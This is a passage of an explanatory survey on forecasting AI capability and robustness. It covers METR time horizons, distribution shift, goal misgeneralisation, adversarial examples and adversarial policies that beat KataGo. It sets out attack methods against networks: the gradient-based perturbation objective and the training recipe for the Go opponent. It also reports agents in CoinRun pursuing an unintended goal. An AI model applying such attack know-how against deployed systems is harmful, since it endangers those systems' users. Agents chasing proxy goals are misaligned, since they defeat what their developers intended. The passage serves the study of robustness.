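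The longest record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them itself in the next. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This hit rate depends heavily on how bold the predictions were.

### The length of tasks that models complete

Benchmark scores stop being informative as they approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no such limit. METR times human experts on software tasks, then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the time the humans took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

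In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months over six years. It predicted that AI agents would be able to do many week-long tasks if this trend continued for another two to four years. They reached that point in less than two years. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November 2026 update found that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months.

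The forecast correctly predicted exponential growth but got the rate wrong. Over 20 months, doubling every seven months would have raised a 50-minute time horizon to about 6 hours, whereas doubling every 3.6 months raises it to about 39 hours. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, reported the faster rate but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to use a sizable share of compute. A tenfold rise per year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

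The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a re-analysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's longer tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

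Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the measured growth in horizons may come from models passing through this easier range.

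A horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks a model will complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much real work.

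*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest suite, which includes more work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times too long. These ratios count against using the trend to forecast how much of a company's research AI can do unaided, but they do not refute METR's measurements, because they rely on an estimate of METR's horizons and compare different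 tasks.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR has also examined whether the pace of improvement is changing. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

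The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one, much like Ruan and colleagues' general score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on this index at a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different analysis methods give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier rate was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case.

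Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research. Forecasters had expected less here too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

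### Fixed recipes and changing ones

Forecasts from controlled runs have often come within a few points of the true benchmark score, while Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was already 62 points too low with three months left. The forecasters may be equally skilled, but they face different problems. A researcher running a controlled experiment holds the training recipe fixed and chooses the compute, whereas someone forecasting the whole field must also predict what will be invented.

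At a fixed budget, the ceiling moved furthest in mathematics, and Todd's two large forecasting errors were in mathematics and programming. In both subjects, developers came to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A curve fitted to models trained before that change could not be used to predict how much it would improve results.

Even when recipes change, a trend over time can forecast well if improvements arrive at a steady pace, without anyone knowing what the next improvement will be. METR's doubling time has been fairly steady since 2024, but the evidence from Anthropic suggests that the pace can change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if compute is growing as before, better methods must account for the whole increase in the pace of progress. If compute used to provide 40% of progress and methods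 60%, then for total progress to double, the contribution from methods must rise from 60% to 160% of the former total, so methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast. A forecaster who extrapolated from the trend up to October 2025 would have assumed that methods kept improving at the same rate.

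## Tests under changed conditions

Todd's worst forecasts failed because developers changed how they trained their models. Predictions about a network whose weights are fixed can also fail, because its inputs may change. Researchers study this by testing networks on new hospitals, speakers or kitchens. Unlike a deliberate attacker, they do not search for inputs that make the network fail.

The results differ in kind as well as size. Sometimes accuracy drops by an amount that a forecaster could have calculated from other networks' results. In other cases, networks that scored equally on the old inputs score very differently on the new ones. An agent may also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong target.

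### Kinds of distribution shift

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but not the right answer to each input | Vision: wildlife photographs from a new camera angle |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of different groups | Speech: more speakers with an accent that was rare in training |
| Concept shift | The right answer to the same input | Language: "Who is the prime minister?" after an election |
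| Correlation shift | Two features that went together in training come apart | Games: a coin is no longer at the end of the level |

Real changes often combine several of these. A new hospital may have different scanners, different patients and different rates of disease.

### A rebuilt ImageNet test

A model's accuracy can fall on new test data even when researchers try to collect that data in the same way as the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

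Chance explains only about one point of the ImageNet drop, since the new test has 10,000 images. Developers' years of tuning networks against the old test don't seem to explain the rest, because the newest networks would then have lost the most. Instead, each point gained on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so a forecaster who relied on the old test would have predicted the ranking well but greatly overestimated the scores. Recht and colleagues could almost exactly recover the original scores by using only the easiest images in their pool, so they concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

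### Accuracy on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new inputs against its accuracy on the old ones. The points often fell very close to a straight line when both axes used the probit scale.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted this line to 50 networks:

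probit(new accuracy) = 0.946 × probit(old accuracy) − 0.309

A score of 80% on the old test has a probit of 0.842. The line maps this to a probit of 0.487, which corresponds to 68.7% on the new test.

Recht and colleagues had fitted a straight line to ordinary percentages. Applying both formulas to three of their classifiers shows why the probit scale helps.

| Classifier | Old test | New test | Line in percentages | Line on the probit scale |
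|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data of the same kind moved models along the line but not away from it.

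Miller and colleagues derive such a line for a simple case. Suppose the examples of two classes form two bell-shaped clouds, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary halfway between. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, measured in widths of the cloud. If the shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, then for every such classifier

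probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

The shift may also push the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of that push runs parallel to the boundary, so it has little effect.

The theory covers only two classes and flat boundaries. It also predicts that an accuracy of 50% will stay the same, whereas the fitted ImageNet line predicts a fall to 38%. But the theory helps explain one exception. If the clouds are longer in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in every direction affects some classifiers more than others. When the team added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

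A more worrying exception is Camelyon17, a test of finding tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Models that were right 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem, in which networks with equal scores on the usual test differ in ways the test does not measure. Here, accuracy at the familiar hospitals is nearly useless for predicting accuracy at the new one.

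### Groups that break the trend

A line can also fit the results for the whole test set well even when the trend is reversed in part of it. Suppose network A scores 80% and network B scores 70% on nine tenths of the new images, but A scores 30% and B scores 50% on the rest. Overall, A scores 75% and B scores 68%, although A is 20 points worse on the smaller group.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent groups of images that break the line in this way. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the models that scored best on the old data tended to get wrong. Because they were searching for such groups, their results are better evidence that the groups exist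 than of how common they are. Teney, Lin and colleagues also found reversed trends on several real datasets.

One reason networks fail under changed conditions is that they rely on misleading clues in the training data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that simple classifiers trained by gradient descent can do this even when the real features would make the task easy. Wrong labels can worsen the problem. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to recognise coloured digits whose colour was a better clue in training than in the test. When few labels were wrong, networks that did better on data like the training data also did better on the test, but when many were wrong, those networks did worse on the test unless training stopped before they had memorised the wrong labels.

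### Broad training data

For years, almost every network stayed close to the ImageNet line, until OpenAI trained CLIP to match images to text using 400 million captioned images from the web. A typical ImageNet network with 75% accuracy loses about 12 points on the rebuilt test, while CLIP models lose about 6. Researchers call the difference between a network's actual score and the score the line predicts its effective robustness, so CLIP's is about 6 points.

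CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the loss function. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. With the same images, training on captions made the network no more robust. They also trained on about 15 million varied web images without a language model and got results similar to CLIP's. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on random subsets lowered accuracy without moving networks off the line.

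They conclude that variety in the training images is the main cause. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found something similar for language models, where changing the training data shifted the relation between two losses much more than changing the architecture did.

Variety in the training data helps only when it is relevant to the change. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the line relating networks' accuracy under the original and new conditions for wildlife photographs, but not for satellite images. They suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

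Models trained on web data are also harder to test, because it is hard to establish which conditions are new to them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the usual tests are too easy for CLIP, possibly because its training data contained similar images. More recent models still fail on sufficiently unusual images. In *OODBench* (2026), one open model answered 85% of two-choice questions correctly on ordinary images but only 48% on unusual ones, which is no better than guessing. The share of positive cases it recognised fell from 84% to 28%. The paper also reports that making models larger does not by itself solve the problem.

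### Speech

In speech recognition, error rates often depend on who is speaking. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could not explain it.

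Those systems are now old, but large gaps remain for some kinds of speech. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (Madden, Stone and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Whisper Large got 89% of words wrong on songs in Jamaican Patois. The same model gets about 5% wrong in standard English. The songs differ from standard English speech in both language and musical accompaniment, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes to the errors.

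A small amount of suitable data helped more than size. After training on 40 hours of transcribed songs, the smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 70%, and the medium one 30%. Madden and colleagues fitted a scaling law to these results:

word error rate ∝ M^(−0.255) · D^(−0.269)

Here M is the number of weights and D is the hours of songs. According to this law, doubling the data should cut errors by 17% at any model size. Between 20 and 40 hours, the actual cut was 11% for the smallest model and 25% for the medium one, so the formula averages over a real difference between model sizes. Developers also could not have used the law before training on some songs, which is when they would most want a forecast.

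### Reworded and renumbered problems

One simple test of a language model is to change a familiar problem without changing the method needed to solve it. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and co-authors at Apple turned questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores generally fell when the numbers changed. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered every model's score, in some cases by more than half.

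Those figures are not a reliable guide to current models, which are far better at mathematics and may have trained on similar templates. Zhang and colleagues used a new mathematics competition to check for leaked test questions, but its problems differ from earlier ones in many ways at once, so we cannot tell from the results whether a model that solves one problem would still solve it with different numbers.

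### Robots in altered scenes

Recent robot models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Many of them succeed in over 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. The table shows the range of success rates for the six models in their study that scored between 94% and 98% on the original tasks, and the results for a newer model from *ΔWAM* (2026).

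| Change | Six models from 2025 | ΔWAM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 79–93% | 94% |
| Lighting | 59–92% | 87% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61–84% | 91% |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 34–77% | 58% |
| Starting pose of the robot | 7–50% | 96% |
| Camera position | 4–60% | 61% |

Accuracy on the original tasks poorly predicts accuracy after the camera moves. π0 scored 94% on the original tasks and its variant π0-fast scored 86%, but after a camera change π0 scored 16% and π0-fast scored 66%. A rising line like the one for ImageNet could not fit both models.

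The type of change is a better guide to how much performance drops. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera and to starting positions than to lighting and background. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a new model lost 1.6 points when the lighting changed and 78.8 points when the camera moved. ΔWAM is an exception to this pattern, because it performs very well with new starting poses.

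Hardware explains part of the pattern. One of the six models came in two versions, with and without a camera on the robot's wrist. When the main camera moved, the version with the wrist camera succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 17% for the version without it. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so it still gives a familiar close-up view.

A model's score can also stay stable when its instructions are reworded because the model ignores them, rather than because it understands them well. Rewording the instructions had a fairly small effect on many models, but when Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, one model did about as well as before on a group of tasks involving different objects. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models often still went for the original object.

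*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to memorised links between scenes and movements. Its tests include moving the objects and changing the task. According to *RageVLA* (2026), several well-known models score zero on nearly all tests of these two kinds, and the best model, π0.5, averages 11%. π0.5 succeeds in 85% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, so a high score on one set of changes does not guarantee a high score on another. An overall average can also hide complete failure on some kinds of change. OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

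Robots controlled by ordinary program code can fail in similar circumstances. In *SEAR* (2026), an AI model wrote control programs that succeeded in 94% of standard LIBERO tests, 66% of tests with faulty hardware and 48% of LIBERO-PRO tests. The programs locate the object again before each movement, so they can correct for a weak motor, but only while the camera stays in place.

The timing of a change also affects the result. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), the model X-VLA scored 11 to 22 points higher when the camera moved partway through a task than when it moved before the task began, probably because the arm had already approached the object by then.

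On real robots, a change in the room may have little effect on the images the network receives. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a test of four models on a small robot arm in normal and very dim light. The success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points in dim light, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 19, so the test doesn't rule out a serious loss. Images from the main camera were only 3% darker, probably because the cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the networks handle dark images.

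### Goal misgeneralisation

In most of the failures described so far, the network can no longer do its task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found agents that could still do a task, but not the one their developers intended. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right in the standard levels. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

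This is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent acts capably under new conditions but earns little reward, because it behaves as if the reward were for something else. The reward in training was correct, but running to the right and fetching the coin earned the same amount, so the reward could not favour either. For the same reason, Hilton and colleagues' scaling law for failures in CoinRun cannot be used to detect the problem if the coin stays in its usual place.

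The widely varied layouts of the training levels did not help, but placing the coin randomly in just 2% of those levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another method, ACE, corrected the failure by letting the agent keep learning in the altered levels without reward.

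Predicting which wrong target an agent will learn is harder. CoinRun agents might have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different targets. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the reward had specified colour over shape.

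They suggest that agents favour targets that are simpler than the intended one or that they meet more often. A third game fits this idea. Agents were rewarded for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. The team designed these games to make a wrong target possible, so the results show that the failure can happen and what prevents it, but not how often it happens in practice.

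### Estimates without labels

A developer usually has plenty of inputs from a new setting before anyone has labelled them. Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer on the old inputs and on the new ones. When accuracy on the new inputs is linear in accuracy on the old ones on the probit scale, agreement usually follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement and then apply it to a network's known accuracy on the old inputs to estimate its accuracy on the new ones.

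On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line fitted to agreement has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network that scored 80% on the old test, it gives an estimate of 70.7%, compared with 68.7% from the line fitted with labels. On datasets where agreement followed a line, the average error was at most 2 points. On Camelyon17, agreement was as scattered as accuracy, so a developer with no labels from the new hospital could have seen that accuracy there was hard to predict, but not what it would be.

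The method can fail without such a warning. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when networks rely on a misleading clue, their agreement is higher than expected from the line for accuracy, so the estimate is too optimistic. Goal misgeneralisation should be even harder to detect this way, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behaviour in agents trained from different seeds. Such agents would agree with one another while all missing the coin.

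Other label-free methods have similar limits. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods ranked models well under artificial changes, such as added blur, but generally failed under natural ones. Earlier studies had relied heavily on artificial changes, which made the methods look more dependable than they are.

Better methods cannot entirely remove this limit. Suppose a new hospital sends 10,000 unlabelled scans, half of which have an unfamiliar texture. The texture might come from a new scanner or from a disease, and the scans would be the same in both cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a general result: without some assumption that connects the old setting to the new one, more unlabelled inputs cannot show how labels relate to inputs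 in the new setting. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) quantifies the limit for methods that give a set of possible labels instead of one. To guarantee that the set contains the right label 90% of the time under any shift, such a method may have to include 900 of 1,000 labels on average.

A developer can make useful estimates with a suitable assumption about how the data has changed. For example, if only the proportions of the classes change, the developer can estimate the new proportions from the network's outputs and reweight its known error rates. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) assumes a limited kind of shift and reports error estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. But unlabelled data cannot fully confirm such assumptions. Without one, a developer can label a random sample of 400 examples from the new setting, which is enough to estimate accuracy to within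 about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

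## Searches for inputs that make networks fail

Testing a network on a random sample gives a fair estimate of its average accuracy. Worst-case performance is how well the network does when someone who wants it to fail chooses the input, within some stated limit. High average accuracy is very weak evidence of good worst-case performance.

Random tests can miss failures because networks have so many possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Suppose an opponent may change each number by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. That leaves up to 17 choices per number, and up to about 10^3,780 versions of a single photograph. If a network mislabelled one in 10^100 of them, there would be about 10^3,680 failures, but random testing would almost certainly miss them all, so finding one would depend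 on the search method.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a network give a wrong output. The founding study is by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f give a chosen wrong label l:

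minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a sum instead:

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is measured against the target l, and the constant c sets how much the size of the change counts. Like training, the search uses the gradient of the loss, but it adjusts the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

The search succeeded on every image tested. For one network that reads handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, but smaller changes found by the search, averaging 0.065, made the network misread every digit. Some of the altered digits also caused errors in networks they were not designed for, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

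*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes these failures to many tiny effects that add up when the input changes are coordinated and mostly cancel when they are random. The reasoning behind μP relies on the same contrast. Suppose a neuron has n inputs and weights of typical size m. Changing every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the neuron's weighted sum, raises that sum by ε·m·n, while random changes of the same size shift it by only about ε·m·√n. With invented values of ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 150,000, the coordinated change shifts the sum by 10.5 and the random one by about 0.03.

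This argument shows that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples, but not that linearity is their only cause in deep networks. It also suggests a quick attack, which computes the slope of the loss for each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With a fairly large ε of 0.25, a digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When Goodfellow and colleagues included such images in training, a method called adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the rate between 86% and 90%, so it gave almost no protection against the attack.

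Speech recognisers have the same weakness. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a network that turns recordings into text. They picked ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and every time they found a quiet sound that, when added to the recording, made the network produce exactly the chosen words. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. They had full access to the weights and fed the files directly to the network, which makes the attack much easier than playing a sound across a room. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, later made changes that listeners effectively could not hear, and others that still worked in simulated room acoustics.

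### Scaling laws for robustness

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary average loss with an average of worst cases:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the image. The inner search runs at every training step, so each step takes about nine times as much compute. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and that extra compute helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

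Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to this problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images, and added terms for how realistic the images were. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of generated images they had left out of the fit. According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its compute budget. A network with 79 million weights beat it by about a point on the same budget, and a bigger run set a new record of 73.7%.

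So the loss under a fixed kind of attack is about as regular as ordinary loss, at least over the range they tested. But even with perfectly realistic training images, their fitted curve levels off near 90% accuracy, and by their fit, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, nearly a billion times the compute of their largest run. Such a long extrapolation may well be wrong, especially since Lourie and colleagues found that small runs barely constrain the floor of a scaling law.

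Bartoldson and colleagues therefore also checked the ceiling by having three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. If people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the curve's ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these clearly showed a different one. Without those 727 images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. Faulty test images thus account for much of the apparent ceiling, but the remaining 17-point gap is a real weakness in the network. The exact figures are uncertain because the only human raters were three members of the research team.

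More training data alone may not be enough to make a network robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports *certified* accuracy, which counts only images for which a proof shows that no change within the limit can make the network misclassify them. Certified accuracy improved with more generated training images, but for one type of network the gains eventually shrank when the network stayed the same size.

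A more optimistic law comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which relates the share of successful attacks, in per cent, to the number of weights N:

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀ N

Ten times the weights would cut the rate by 13 percentage points. This line cannot hold past about 35 billion weights, where the predicted rate falls below zero. Most of the attacks behind it are alterations such as random noise, masks and changes of style, rather than changes computed to defeat each network. Larger networks handle such alterations better, but that is closer to a test of distribution shift than of the worst case.

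All these laws also assume a fixed list of permitted changes, but an attacker needs only one route that a defence does not cover. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of certified networks, describes a long cycle in which researchers defend image classifiers against one attack and others then find a new attack.

### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats the Go program KataGo almost every time but loses to human amateurs. KataGo was the strongest openly available Go program at the time, and it is far better than any human professional. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because an opponent can only play legal moves, the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win, and average playing strength in board games grows smoothly with compute.

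They used much the same method that produced KataGo, with three changes:

1. The new network played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could query that network but did not use its weights.
3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

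The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. The team then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second opponent against the patched program, with about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

This opponent gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then surrounds and captures the whole group. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Searching further ahead helps, but not enough. These are the results against KataGo without the patch:

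| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searches 10 million, a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last rate comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

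KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the new opponent, and the new opponent beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can describe these results.

The strategy is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

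### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original opponent soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences, and newly trained opponents beat all three. One of the other defences was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

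| Defence | New opponent's strategy | Positions the defender searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, final opponent | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, separate opponent | Ring | 512 | 81% |
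| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This weakness was new, whereas most of the others were variants of the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on FAR.AI's article *Beyond the Board*, gave little importance to the differences between these variants. A human player can stop them all about equally easily, but what KataGo learned from one kind of ring evidently did not carry over well to the next.

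The transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause of the problem. The cause could still be self-play or something about deep learning in general.

In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the opponent it trained on, when it searched 256 positions per move. Finding the opponents took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. But a new opponent could still win most games after training with less than 5% of the defender's compute, so a developer who tested only with known opponents would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

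The defences did make attacks harder. That same opponent won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. A different ring opponent, described in *Beyond the Board*, beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 positions and 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. Nobody has fitted a curve to estimate how many attacks would be enough.

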